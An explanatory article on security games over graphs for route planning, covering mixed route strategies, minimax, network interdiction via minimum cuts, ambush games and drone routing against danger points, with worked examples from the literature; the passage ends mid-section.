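# Security Games on Graphs for Route Planning: Attacks on Vertices and Attacks on Edges

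## What is a security game on a graph, and why would a vehicle choose its route at random?

A security game on a graph is a mathematical model of a contest over a network. In route planning, a vehicle must travel between two places while a hidden opponent prepares an attack somewhere along the way. The vehicle may be a delivery drone, an autonomous car, a supply truck or an official's limousine. Its planner wants to minimize a quantity such as travel time, fuel use or expected damage, and the opponent wants to maximize it. Each side's best plan depends on what the other side does, so the subject belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several people's choices.

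Joseph (2005), in *Path-Planning Strategies for Ambush Avoidance*, a master's thesis at MIT, considers a VIP who drives from home to work at about the same hour every morning and back again in the evening. An ambusher needs only to learn which road he uses. An aid convoy that runs daily from one depot to one distribution site has the same problem. Such travellers rarely have spare vehicles to use as decoys, so they have to vary the route, and Joseph's impression was that most security staff did this by intuition and experience. It is not obvious how to do this well, because some roads are longer or more exposed than others, and a driver who goes through five roads in a fixed order is nearly as predictable as one who never changes. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, trace the mathematical version of the problem to Ruckle,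 who took an older duel between a battleship and a bomber and set it on a grid of points.

### The graph and the table

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. On a road map, the vertices are intersections and the edges are the stretches of road between them. Each edge has a numerical cost for crossing it. A path is a sequence of edges, each starting where the previous one ended, and a route is a path from the origin to the destination. The defender picks the vehicle's route, and the attacker picks where to strike.

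Game theorists write such a contest as a table. Each row is an action available to the defender (here, a route), each column is an action available to the attacker (here, a place to strike), and the entry where they cross is the defender's loss. The game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, in which case one table is enough for both players. A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the rows or columns. The player sets these probabilities beforehand, then uses a die or a random number generator to choose the action.

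### Two roads and one ambush

Suppose two roads lead from origin to destination and share no stretch. The short road takes 20 minutes and the long one 30. The attacker can strike one of them, which adds 40 minutes to the trip of a vehicle on that road.

| | Attack on the short road | Attack on the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle takes the short road | 60 | 20 |
| Vehicle takes the long road | 30 | 70 |

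A planner who always sends the vehicle by the short road must expect 60 minutes, because an attacker who has noticed the habit will wait there. Always taking the long road is worse, at 70 minutes, so 60 is the best the planner can guarantee with a fixed route. If the attacker always waits on the short road, the vehicle takes the long road instead and the attacker gets only 30 minutes. Always waiting on the long road yields 20. This leaves a gap between the 30 minutes the attacker can guarantee and the 60 the defender can.

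Now suppose the defender chooses a road by tossing a coin. If the attack falls on the short road, the defender's loss is 60 or 30 with equal chance, which averages 45. If it falls on the long road, the loss is 20 or 70, which also averages 45, so the attacker's choice no longer affects the average.

The defender can calculate the best probability for each road. Let p be the probability that the vehicle takes the short road. The expected cost is then 60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p against an attack on the short road, and 20p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 50p against an attack on the long one. The defender wants to minimize the larger of these two costs. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the larger is smallest when they are equal. Solving 30 + 30p = 70 − 50p gives p = 1/2 and an expected cost of 45. The attacker can use the same method. If he strikes the short road with probability q, the vehicle's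 expected cost is 20 + 40q on the short road and 70 − 40q on the long one. These are equal at q = 5/8, where both are again 45. Karlin and Peres (2015) call this method equalizing payoffs in their textbook draft *Game Theory, Alive*. It works because a player who did better with one of his actions than with another would shift probability towards it, and so would not yet have found his best mix.

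The defender chooses the two roads with equal probability because an attack adds 40 minutes on either one, so favouring the short road would give the attacker a better target. The attacker favours the short road because he has to cancel its 10-minute advantage. He attacks it with probability 5/8 and the other with probability 3/8, and the difference of 1/4, times 40 minutes, is exactly 10 minutes.

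The figure of 45 is an average, and single trips vary widely. If both sides play their best mixes, the vehicle takes the long road and meets the ambush there on three trips in sixteen. Its loss is then 70, which is worse than anything that can happen to a vehicle that always takes the short road. For a daily commute, the average is probably what matters. Someone who makes the journey once and cannot absorb a loss of 70 has some reason to hesitate before choosing at random.

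Mixing is not always necessary. Suppose an attack added only 8 minutes instead of 40. The short road would then take at most 28 minutes, less than the long road takes without an attack, so the defender should always take the short road and the attacker should always strike it. The entry 28 is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, so neither player gains by switching roads if the other does not. Karlin and Peres call such an entry a saddle point. In this example, the saddle point disappears once an attack adds more than 10 minutes, the difference between the two roads' travel times without an attack.

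### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the two sides' best guarantees are equal if both players may use mixed strategies. This shared guarantee is called the value of the game. The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected cost at or below the value whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that keeps it at or above the value whatever route the vehicle takes. In the example the value is 45. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only his own strategy.

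Choosing the road by coin toss protects the defender against the cleverest possible attacker, but she does no better against a foolish one. If the attacker strikes the short road every day, she still loses 45 on average, though she would lose only 30 if she always took the long road.

The guarantee also depends on the table being right. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025) apply the cost structure of the two-road example to road networks. Each edge has a travel cost, plus a penalty if the attacker has struck it, and the attacker's budget may cover several edges. They developed the model with the US Office of Naval Research. One simulated trip runs from the Marine air station at Miramar to Carlsbad in Southern California, on a graph of 10,440 vertices. They gave an attack on a bridge or other elevated road a 50% chance of destroying the vehicle, and an attack elsewhere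 a 20% chance. At the largest budget, an attacker who knows that the vehicle will take the fastest route can place five attacks on elevated segments, which reduces the vehicle's chance of getting through to about 3%. A fixed route that avoids exposed segments gets through 10% of the time, and the randomized plan gets through 70% of the time.

Those odds are assumptions, so the gaps between the three results are more informative than any single result. The gaps also depend on the map. On a longer trip from Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, where the roads pass through a few bottlenecks, the randomized plan got through 29% of the time, against less than 2% for the fastest route. Bottlenecks can be defined precisely using minimum cuts, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates origin from destination. Underestimating the attacker can lose much of the benefit of randomizing.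 On the Miramar map, a plan that Černý and colleagues had computed for an attacker with a budget of 1 got through only half the time when the budget was 2, whereas the correct plan would have got through 83% of the time.

Writing out the whole table is impractical on maps of this size. Joseph tried it for a small map of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 50 intersections, about 450 routes and 19,600 ways to place three ambushes, and the calculation was too large for a desktop computer of the time. Černý and colleagues avoid the full table with a procedure called the double oracle. It first solves a small game with only a handful of routes and attack plans. It then searches the full map for each side's best reply to the other's current mix, adds those replies to the table, and solves the game again, repeating until neither side has a reply that helps by more than a small tolerance. Their runs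 took between about a second and a few minutes.

### Who moves first

So far, each player has chosen without knowing the other's choice. Many security models instead use a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then responds. This seems to fit an ambusher who watches a convoy's habits for weeks before attacking.

In a zero-sum game this change of order does not hurt the leader, as long as she reveals only her mixed strategy. Roth (2017), in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, describes the order of play as one player announcing a strategy and the other replying. The defender in the example can announce that she tosses a coin, and the attacker will still get 45 on average. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, state the general result that simultaneous play and leader-follower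 play give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games. Boidot and colleagues point out that an opponent who watches many trips can at best work out the probabilities, and will still not know which path the convoy takes today.

The order of moves matters if the player who moves second sees the outcome of the coin toss. If the attacker learns today's route in time to move his ambush, the travel time goes back up to 60 minutes, because the defender's best choice is then the short road with an attack on it. If the defender learns where the ambush is, the travel time falls to 30 minutes. The average is 45 minutes when neither side can see the other's actual move, so seeing it is worth 15 minutes to either player in this game.

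Order can also matter because the game may not be zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example. The leader always earns one point more from action a than from action b, and two points more from either action if the follower answers with d instead of c. The follower earns a point from c if she plays a, and a point from d if she plays b. When they move at the same time, she plays a, he answers c, and she gets 1. If she can first commit to playing a and b half the time each, he is indifferent between c and d, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing d, she gets 2.5 on average. (A slight extra weight on b would make him strictly prefer d, so she can get almost 2.5 without relying on the tie.) Commitment helps here because she can steer him towards an outcome that suits them both, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

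A real attacker's gains may not equal the defender's losses. An ambusher may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, and be indifferent to delaying the vehicle by ten minutes. Korzhyk and colleagues studied non-zero-sum games in which a defender guards targets. They proved that if the defender's resources can cover any subset of the targets they can cover together, her best strategy when she commits first and the attacker observes it is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move simultaneously. She therefore need not know whether the attacker is watching. The result fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

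### Who is the defender?

The defender's role differs between papers. In route planning the defender travels and the attacker lies in wait, but in work on checkpoints and police patrols the defender blocks roads and the attacker travels. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, wrote for the Mumbai police, who had begun to set up road checkpoints after the attacks of 2008. Their attacker picks a path from a landing spot on the coast to a target in the city, and their defender distributes a limited number of checkpoints over the edges. Tsai, Yin and colleagues, in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, treat the Seoul subway the same way, with stations as vertices and police officers riding the trains between them. In Washburn and Wood (1995), *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network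 Interdiction*, the traveller is a drug smuggler and the blocker represents US and allied forces.

| Source | Who travels | Who blocks or lies in wait |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph | Player 1 (VIP or convoy) | Player 2 (hostile forces) |
| Černý and colleagues | Blue | Red |
| Jain and colleagues | Attacker | Defender |
| Tsai and colleagues | Attacker | Defender |
| Washburn and Wood | Evader | Interdictor |

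The mathematics mostly carries over once the names are changed, so a method for placing checkpoints can also be used to predict where a convoy might be ambushed. The payoffs can differ, though. In the Mumbai game, one checkpoint on the path is enough to stop the traveller and a second adds nothing, whereas in *Contested Route Planning* every attack along the route adds its own penalty. This difference strongly affects how hard the game is to solve. When penalties add up, the traveller can give each edge an expected length (its travel cost, plus the penalty times the chance of an attack there) and run an ordinary shortest-path calculation. When they do not, this method doesn't work, and Jain and colleagues prove that finding the traveller's best reply is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

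### Where, how long, and who sees what

One of the three main differences between models of a travelling defender is where the attack happens. Joseph puts ambushes at vertices because this simplifies some of the calculations, and remarks that the approach would also work for edges. Drone models often use vertices too, called danger points, from which an attacker can reach a passing drone. Černý and colleagues put attacks on edges, and Boidot and colleagues let an ambush cover an area that may contain many vertices.

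Security games also differ in how long an attack lasts. In all the games above, an attack is a single event with a fixed loss or a fixed chance of success. *Secure Route Planning Using Dynamic Games with Stopping States* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2020) divides the journey along an edge into time steps. At each step the attacker may attack or wait, and the vehicle may switch on a countermeasure at a cost. If both act in the same step, the vehicle detects the attack and disables it permanently. Banik and Bopardikar contrast this with earlier work on drones, in which attacks were static and took place on vertices. They therefore changed both the place and the duration of the attack, so comparing their results with the earlier ones cannot by itself show which change caused a difference.

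The last choice is what each player knows. Joseph distinguishes single-stage games, in which both players decide everything at the outset, from multi-stage games, in which the ambusher follows the vehicle's position and uses it to choose his next site. The traveller may also know less than she does in the two-road table. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), she has only subjective probabilities for the payoffs on the graph and a guess about how her opponent thinks. He may spoil her best available option, or he may expect her to anticipate that and spoil the second best. She then plans against the opponent she believes she has. She can do better than with the minimax mix if she is right about him, but she loses its guarantee if she is wrong.

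## How do a network's bottlenecks set the safest mix of routes?

The simplest static attack is a hidden checkpoint on one edge. Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood solved this case in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*. The defender (their "evader") picks a path from origin to destination, and the attacker (their "interdictor") picks one edge to inspect.

Each edge e has a known detection probability p_e, the chance that the attacker catches the vehicle if it crosses e while he is inspecting e. If he is inspecting any other edge, the vehicle crosses e undetected. The defender wants the lowest overall chance of detection, and for now she ignores travel time.

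The full table is again impractical on all but small maps. *Conflito em Redes* (Machado and Sinotti, 2004) uses a small network whose 17 edges already give 23 routes, and a medium-sized one with about 58,000 routes. Washburn and Wood avoid the table by treating the game as a flow problem.

### Turning detection probabilities into capacities

Let f_e be the probability that the vehicle crosses edge e. If the attacker inspects e, he catches the vehicle with probability p_e f_e. He will choose the edge where this product is largest, so the defender wants the smallest v for which p_e f_e ≤ v on every edge.

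The probabilities f_e form a flow of one unit from the origin to the destination, and whatever enters a vertex along the way also leaves it. Dividing this flow by v gives a flow of size 1/v, and the condition on each edge becomes f_e/v ≤ 1/p_e. Each edge e therefore has a capacity of 1/p_e, the most it can carry. A smaller v means a larger flow, so the defender's best v is 1/F, where F is the maximum flow from origin to destination under these capacities.

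The attacker's half of the argument uses Ford and Fulkerson's theorem from the 1950s that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut. The attacker takes a minimum cut and inspects each of its edges e with probability (1/p_e)/F. These probabilities add up to 1 because the capacities in the cut add up to F. Every route crosses the cut, and if it crosses at edge e, the attacker catches the vehicle there with probability p_e × (1/p_e)/F, which is 1/F for any e. The attacker can therefore guarantee a capture probability of at least 1/F. The defender can keep it to at most 1/F, so the value of the game is 1/F.

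Suppose a cut has two edges with detection probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and the rest of the network is safe enough not to affect the result. The capacities are 2 and 4, so F is 6 and the value is 1/6.

| Edge | Detection probability | Capacity | Vehicle crosses it | Attacker inspects it | Chance of detection if he always inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6 |
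| B | 0.25 | 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/6 |

A defender who always used B would have a 1/4 chance of being caught once the attacker noticed. Tossing a coin between A and B would be no better, because the attacker could wait on A and catch her with probability 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/4. Mixing the two routes in the right proportions lowers the risk.

The attacker spends most of his time on the edge where he is worse at catching anyone, because the defender mostly goes there. Washburn, in *Ratio Game on a Network*, finds the same pattern in a model of roadside bombs, where one side plants mines and the other sends teams to clear them. If every edge is a complete route by itself, the miner concentrates on the least vulnerable edges, but if there is only one route, he concentrates on its most vulnerable edges because traffic has no other route.

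### What a bottleneck does

The minimum cut alone determines the value of the game, so improvements elsewhere don't lower the defender's risk. Suppose A and B are bridges that meet at a junction on the far bank, and three streets lead from there to the destination, each with a detection probability of 0.4. Each street has capacity 2.5, so the three can carry 7.5, while the bridges can carry only 6. Adding a fourth street would leave the defender's risk at 1/6. Adding a third bridge with a detection probability of 0.5 would raise the bridges' capacity to 8 and make the three streets the bottleneck. The risk would fall to 1/7.5, or about 13%, and the attacker would move his inspections from the bridges to the streets.

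If the attacker always catches a vehicle on the edge he chooses, every capacity is 1, and the maximum flow is the largest number of routes that share no edge. The defender picks one of these routes with equal probability, and the attacker picks one edge of the minimum cut in the same way. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) sets out this solution for data packets on a computer network.

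The result is older than the 1995 paper. Wollmer (1968), in *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, derived it at the RAND Corporation for attacks on both edges and vertices. His concern was infiltration and counterinsurgency. Infiltrators need so few supplies that bombing can never reduce a network's capacity below what they require, so the interceptor has to meet them on the way. With capacities of 1/p and a minimum cut of capacity V, the infiltrator's best chance of getting through is 1 − 1/V. (One step of the memorandum prints the probability of guarding a place in the cut as p/V. This is a slip, because those numbers would not add up to 1, and Wollmer's computer program uses the capacities instead.)

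In Wollmer's worked example, an attacker places ten forces on a network of 9 vertices and 15 edges, and each force stops an infiltrator two times in three. The first three forces go to the origin, the destination and one vertex in the middle, the bottlenecks that every route must pass through. Each of these placements cuts the infiltrator's chance of getting through by two thirds, from 1 to 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27. Wollmer guarantees an optimal plan only for one force and calls the plans for several forces optimal or nearly so.

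The argument also weakens when several vehicles travel at once. Calinescu and colleagues let a defender route one vehicle for each of several origin-destination pairs and count how many the attacker hits. With two pairs on a two-way network and an attack on one edge, the expected number of hits is the largest of three fractions: 1 over the size of each pair's own minimum cut, and 2 over the size of the smallest cut that separates both pairs, because both vehicles must cross that cut. For three or more pairs and two or more attacked edges, the cut argument fails, and they leave the problem open. Machado and Sinotti face a similar difficulty when fixed shares of the traffic must use each origin and destination, as when a planner has estimates of where smugglers produce and sell. One maximum-flow calculation is not enough, so they repeat it, tightening the limits at the endpoints each time until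 the total stops falling.

### Adding travel costs

Most vehicles do care how long the trip takes. Let c_e be the cost of travelling along edge e, and let d_e be the expected loss from an attack there, that is, the chance that the attack succeeds times the damage it does. The defender now solves this problem:

- minimise the sum of c_e f_e over all edges, plus v;
- keep d_e f_e ≤ v on every edge;
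- make the f_e a flow of one unit from origin to destination, with no f_e below zero.

The sum is the average travel cost, and v is the average loss when the attacker chooses the most damaging target. Both the objective and the conditions are linear in f_e and v, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve on large networks. Setting every c_e to zero gives the maximum-flow result again, with d_e in place of p_e.

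The program doesn't need a list of routes because the expected cost depends only on how often the vehicle uses each edge. Travel costs add up along a route, and a single attack hits only if the vehicle crosses the attacked edge. Two mixes of routes with the same f_e on every edge therefore have the same expected cost. The program has one unknown per edge, plus v, and roughly one condition per edge and one per vertex. This shortcut fails in games like the Mumbai one, where any one of several checkpoints is enough to stop the attacker, because the chance of crossing at least one checkpoint depends on which edges lie on the same route.

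The program returns only edge probabilities, but a driver needs a route, which she can draw at random as she goes. If the vehicle leaves a junction by one road with f = 0.3 and by another with f = 0.1, she takes the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4 when she gets there. Calinescu and colleagues describe this method for packets and require a solution without loops. When every c_e is positive, the best solution has no loops, because a loop adds travel cost without making the vehicle safer.

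In the earlier example with roads of 20 and 30 minutes and an attack that adds 40, the program splits the vehicle evenly. The average travel time is 25 minutes and v is 20, for a total of 45, as before. The bottleneck still limits the defender, because with capacities of 1/40 on each road no mix can reduce v below 20. Travel time determines whether reaching that minimum is worthwhile. When an attack adds only 8 minutes, the defender stays on the short road, because an even split would reduce v from 8 to 4 but add 5 minutes of driving.

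### Ambushes on road maps and in open country

A second group of researchers reached the same mathematics by studying ambushes. Ruckle's games took place on a rectangle, which one player crossed from side to side while the other placed barriers in its columns. Joseph noted that the exact solutions were hard to apply to an irregular city map. He and his supervisor, Eric Feron, developed a single-stage game in which the map can be any graph. Each vertex i has its own loss α_i, which is usually zero at the well-guarded origin and destination, and losses add up if the vehicle meets several ambushes. Joseph's program is the one above with ambushes at vertices and no travel costs.

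Leaving out travel costs has a drawback. Boidot and Feron (2012), in *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*, compared Joseph's mix with two planners that always return the same route, and let the attacker learn each planner's route choices over many trips.

| Planner | Average length | Chance of ambush, first trip | Chance of ambush, after many trips | Expected loss, after many trips |
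|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 89.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| Shortest route | 31.24 | 0.33 | 1 | 5.99 |
| Single low-risk route | 40.87 | 0.33 | 1 | 6.43 |

The mix limits the attacker to one success in three, but its trips are nearly three times as long as necessary. Boidot and Feron then gave length a weight of 1% in the objective and the loss a weight of 99%. The average length dropped from 89.57 to 33.14, though more of the traffic went through a dangerous area. Even a 1% weight on length has a large effect, since 1% of 89.57 is about 0.9, almost as much as the old mix's expected loss of 1.09. The new mix must score at least as well as the old one on the combined objective, so its expected loss cannot exceed about 1.66, which is still well under a third of the loss on either fixed route.

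Many mixes can have the same value, and which one the planner gets depends on the software. On a graph of 8 vertices and 13 edges, one standard algorithm spread the vehicle over seven routes. Another used only three, and the first random choice determined the rest of the route. An attacker who must commit in advance does equally well against either mix. The difference could matter in a multi-stage game, where he can follow the vehicle.

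Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, proved the link to maximum flow for ambushes at vertices. If every ambush causes the same loss, the value is 1/κ, where κ is the largest number of routes that share no vertex except the origin and destination. In one of their examples, the origin leads to three vertices, each of these leads to the same two vertices, and both of those lead to the destination. This gives six routes, but the value is 1/2 because every route goes through one of the last two vertices. They believed their proof was the first complete one connecting ambush games with maximum flows, but Wollmer's method already covered vertices, and their result is the special case where every p is 1.

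The extension to open terrain is newer. The vehicle can go anywhere in a region with obstacles, and the attacker picks a point and catches anything that passes within a distance R. A cut becomes a chain of gaps between obstacles, reaching from one edge of the region to the other. An ambusher covers a width of 2R, so closing a gap of width s takes s/(2R) ambush positions, rounded up. The value of the game is 1 over the smallest number of positions that can close a chain. The defender draws that many paths, all more than 2R apart, and picks one at random.

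The rounding can change where the bottleneck is. Suppose R is 1 km and the vehicle must cross two lines of obstacles, the first with three gaps of 2.2 km each and the second with one gap of 7 km. The first line has the smaller total opening, 6.6 km, but closing it takes six positions, two per gap, while closing the second takes four. The wide gap is therefore the bottleneck, and the vehicle runs a risk of 1/4. In one example from Boidot and colleagues, the number of positions falls from seven to three when R grows from 0.5 to 1.3.

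### When the traveller sees the damage first

In all these games the defender chooses her route without knowing where the attack is. Eitan Israeli and Kevin Wood studied the opposite case, shortest-path interdiction. The attacker first destroys or lengthens a limited number of edges, and the traveller then sees the damaged network and takes the shortest remaining route. This is a Stackelberg game in which the follower sees the leader's actual move, as when the defender in the two-road example learned where the ambush was. The attacker therefore gains nothing by randomizing.

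Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, make the same assumption, which they call information transparency, for power grids, subways and airports. The assumption suits a grid operator, who can see which line is down, but it suits a convoy only if drivers hear about the attack in time, as they would with a demolished bridge.

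Bottlenecks matter whether attacks are hidden or visible, but in different ways. Suppose a traveller chooses evenly among four bridges of equal length, and an attacker always succeeds at any bridge he picks. One hidden ambush catches her a quarter of the time, and three catch her three quarters of the time. Three visible demolitions do not harm or delay her, because she can use the fourth bridge. An attacker whose work is visible has to block every crossing, or at least enough of them to force a long detour.

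Visible attacks are also harder to plan. A visible attacker must choose whole edges, whereas a hidden one can divide his probability among edges in any proportion, which keeps the problem linear. Machado and Sinotti recount that Israeli tested several approximate methods in 1999 on random networks of only about 100 vertices, and even with time limits of around an hour, the results did not always show which method was best.

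*On the power of randomization in network interdiction* considers a shipper who wants to move as much as possible rather than a single vehicle.

In the standard version of that problem, as the 2013 paper describes it, the shipper chooses her flow after seeing which edges the attacker has removed. In the game version, she commits to a flow without knowing which edges will be lost, and only the part of it that survives gets through.

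### Repeated trips and secrecy

Whether a model fits a given convoy depends mostly on what each side can learn, and when.

| Model | What the attacker knows | What the defender knows | Repeated trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollmer | Network and detection probabilities | Also the attacker's mix, but not today's position | One crossing |
| Washburn and Wood | Network and detection probabilities | The same | One crossing |
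| Joseph | Network and losses, but not today's route | Network and losses, but not today's ambush | The same trip every day |
| Boidot and Feron | The defender's mix, learned over many trips, but not today's route | Network and losses | Many trips |
| Shortest-path interdiction | Network and costs | The actual damage | One trip after the attack |

In the hidden-attack models, players can reveal their probabilities but must keep each day's choice secret. Washburn's bomb-clearing model shows how much this secrecy can matter. On a network of five edges and four routes, the vehicle's path has an average of 12.6 mines if the miner cannot see where the clearance teams are working, and 21 if he can, because he then copies their allocation. Clearance work is hard to hide for long, so Washburn expects the teams to be tempted to clear a road at the last minute, before the miner can react.

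A daily traveller also has to choose each route at random, independently of earlier trips. If she never uses the same road twice in a row and has only the two bridges A and B, she must alternate between them. An attacker who notices this can wait at the right bridge every day, catching her with probability 0.5 on one trip and 0.25 on the next. The average is 3/8, which is worse than the 0.25 she would face by always taking B.

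Even with the best mix of routes, the risk accumulates over repeated trips. If the chance of detection is 1/6 per trip and an attacker is out every day, the chance of making ten trips without a detection is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Only a larger minimum cut, meaning more or safer crossings at the bottleneck, can improve on that.

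## How does a drone choose its route when attacks come from fixed points?

Unlike a car, a drone can fly almost any line between two places. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2017), in *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems*, represented the possible routes as a graph based on where an attacker could stand. The defender is a vendor who sends a parcel by drone from a warehouse to a customer. Delivery drones have to stay below about 400 feet, within range of a hunting rifle, and someone on a high hill or a tall building can shoot at a passing drone or jam its signals. Such a place is called a danger point.

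Each danger point is a vertex. There are infinitely many flight lines from the warehouse to the customer, but for security they differ only in which danger points they pass and in what order. The vendor would always take the quickest flight between two neighbouring danger points, so each pair needs only one edge. This leaves a finite list of routes. An attack from danger point n succeeds with probability p_n, which is zero at the warehouse and at the customer's address.

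In the ambush games on road maps, each place had a fixed loss. Here a successful attack destroys or captures the drone, and the vendor has to start again from the warehouse with another one. She loses time, and how much depends on how far the drone had flown.

### What a lost drone costs

Let f(n) be the flying time from the warehouse to danger point n along the chosen route, and f(D) the time for the whole route. If the attacker is off the route, the delivery takes f(D).

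In the 2017 paper, Sanjab and colleagues assume that the police clear the route after a loss, so the replacement drone is safe. With probability 1 − p_n the delivery takes f(D), and with probability p_n it takes f(n) + f(D), because the first flight as far as n was wasted. The average is

f(D) + p_n f(n).

Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2019), in *A Game of Drones*, dropped the police. The attacker now stays where he is, and every replacement runs the same risk. They also added a re-handling time t_a, which covers noticing the loss and preparing another drone. Let W be the expected delay from attacks. With probability p_n the vendor loses f(n) + t_a and is then back where she started, with the same expected delay W still ahead of her. So W = p_n (f(n) + t_a + W), and solving for W gives an expected delivery time of

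f(D) + [p_n / (1 − p_n)] (f(n) + t_a).

On average, the vendor loses p_n/(1 − p_n) drones before one gets past the danger point. Suppose the whole flight takes 20 minutes, the danger point is 10 minutes out, and re-handling takes 5 minutes.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected time if police clear the route | Expected time if the threat remains | Drones lost on average if the threat remains |
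|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 80 | 4 |

Re-handling explains only a little of the gap, and repeated losses account for the rest. Adding 5 minutes per lost drone to the cleared-route formula raises its results from 25 to 27.5 minutes and from 28 to 32 minutes. The real figure is probably between those of the two formulas. The police may not come to clear the route, but a vendor who has lost two drones at the same hill would presumably try another way round, while the 2019 formula assumes she keeps using the same route until a drone gets through. Neither formula includes the price of the drones.

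In both formulas, a danger point adds more time the later it comes on the route. On the same 20-minute route, a point with p = 0.5 adds 9 minutes if it is 4 minutes out and the threat remains, and 21 minutes if it is 16 minutes out. An attacker may therefore do better at a spot where he hits less often. With p = 0.4 at 16 minutes he adds 14 minutes, compared with 13.5 for p = 0.6 at 4 minutes.

The loss at a given danger point also depends on how the drone got there. Suppose a drone can reach a junction in 2 minutes or in 8, and from there fly to danger point a or b in one more minute. One vendor sends half her drones by the quick way and on to a, and half by the slow way and on to b. A second vendor sends the quick half to b and the slow half to a. Both use every edge equally often. If the attacker waits at a with p = 0.5 and the police clear the route after a loss, the expected loss is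 0.75 minutes for the first vendor and 2.25 for the second. Because edge frequencies alone no longer determine the expected loss, the flow program that worked for checkpoints fails here, and the planner has to keep track of whole routes.

### Routes against danger points

The 2017 game again uses the full table, with a row for each route and a column for each danger point. The entry for a route and a point n is f(D) + p_n f(n) if the route passes n, and f(D) otherwise. Both players choose at the same time and may randomize their choices.

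To find her best mix of routes, the vendor chooses probabilities y_h to minimize a number u, where her average time must be at most u in every column. Sanjab and colleagues divide the probabilities and these limits by u. The scaled probabilities ŷ_h = y_h/u must then give at most 1 in every column, and they add up to 1/u, so minimizing u means maximizing their sum. This is a linear program with one unknown per route. The attacker has a matching linear program with one unknown per danger point, and both programs give the same expected time.

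For example, a drone might have to choose between two routes that share no danger point. Route A takes 20 minutes and passes a point with p = 0.8, while route B takes 24 minutes and passes a point with p = 0.5. Each point is 10 minutes from the start.

| | Attack on A's danger point | Attack on B's danger point |
|---|---|---|
| Drone takes route A | 28 | 20 |
| Drone takes route B | 24 | 29 |

The vendor should take A with probability 5/13, about 38% of the time, which gives an average delivery time of 25.5 minutes. If the threat remains after a loss and re-handling takes 5 minutes, the entries 28 and 29 become 80 and 39. She should then take A 20% of the time, and the average rises to 35.2 minutes.

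The 2017 simulation uses a graph with 10 vertices and 18 edges. The drone flies from the warehouse (vertex 1) past vertex 2, 3 or 4, then 5 or 6, then 7, 8 or 9, to the customer (vertex 10), which gives 18 possible routes. Sanjab and colleagues call path 8, which passes vertices 3, 5 and 8, the shortest, but by their published edge times it ties with two others at 27 units of time. Path 8 also passes the most dangerous vertex, vertex 8, where p = 0.8.

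A fully rational vendor is more likely to take path 7 or path 9 than path 8. Paths 7 and 9 each take 31 units and pass vertex 7 or 9 instead of vertex 8. An attack at vertex 8 adds 12 units to path 8, while an attack at vertex 7 or 9 adds 8.5 units to the path through it. Vertex 3 hardly matters to her, even with p = 0.4, because a drone that goes down there has flown for only 3 units.

The attacker randomises among vertices 7, 8 and 9 and spends most of his time at 8. In the checkpoint game, he spent most of his time where he was worst at catching anyone. Here he favours 8 because its path is four units shorter than the others and he has to offset that advantage, just as the attacker on two roads had to favour the short one.

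### When the operator sees the attacker's choice

The 2019 paper changes the order of play so that the attacker commits first and the drone's operator sees his choice before responding. This order suits one of the paper's two cases, in which the drone is the intruder and the "attacker" is an anti-drone system guarding a site such as an airport, because an intruder may be able to find out where such a system is. The order is less suitable when the attacker is a hidden rifleman.

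Sanjab and colleagues prove that an attacker who has to pick a single vertex should always choose one on the shortest route, since otherwise the drone flies that route unharmed. For each vertex on it, the operator compares the expected time of staying on the route and risking the attack with the time of the shortest route that avoids the vertex, and chooses the smaller. The attacker therefore picks the vertex where this smaller time is largest. That vertex may be one where the drone stays on the route and risks the attack, or one that forces a long detour.

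The 2019 simulation keeps the layout of 10 vertices and 18 routes but uses new flying times and probabilities, with t_a = 5. The shortest route again passes vertices 3, 5 and 8, and it takes 16.8.

| Vertex attacked | p_n | Time if the drone stays | Time by the best detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 25.2 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 86.7 | 17.7 |

The operator takes the detour in every case, so the attacker should choose vertex 3. Vertex 8 is much more dangerous, but avoiding it delays the drone by less than one unit. Even the attacker's best choice causes a total delay of only 1.3, because a threat in a known place is easy to avoid.

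### Random attacks and a single best route

The attacker can do better by randomizing. In the 2019 model he attacks from vertex n with probability x_n, and the operator knows these probabilities but not where he will strike. A drone that reaches n goes down with probability x_n p_n.

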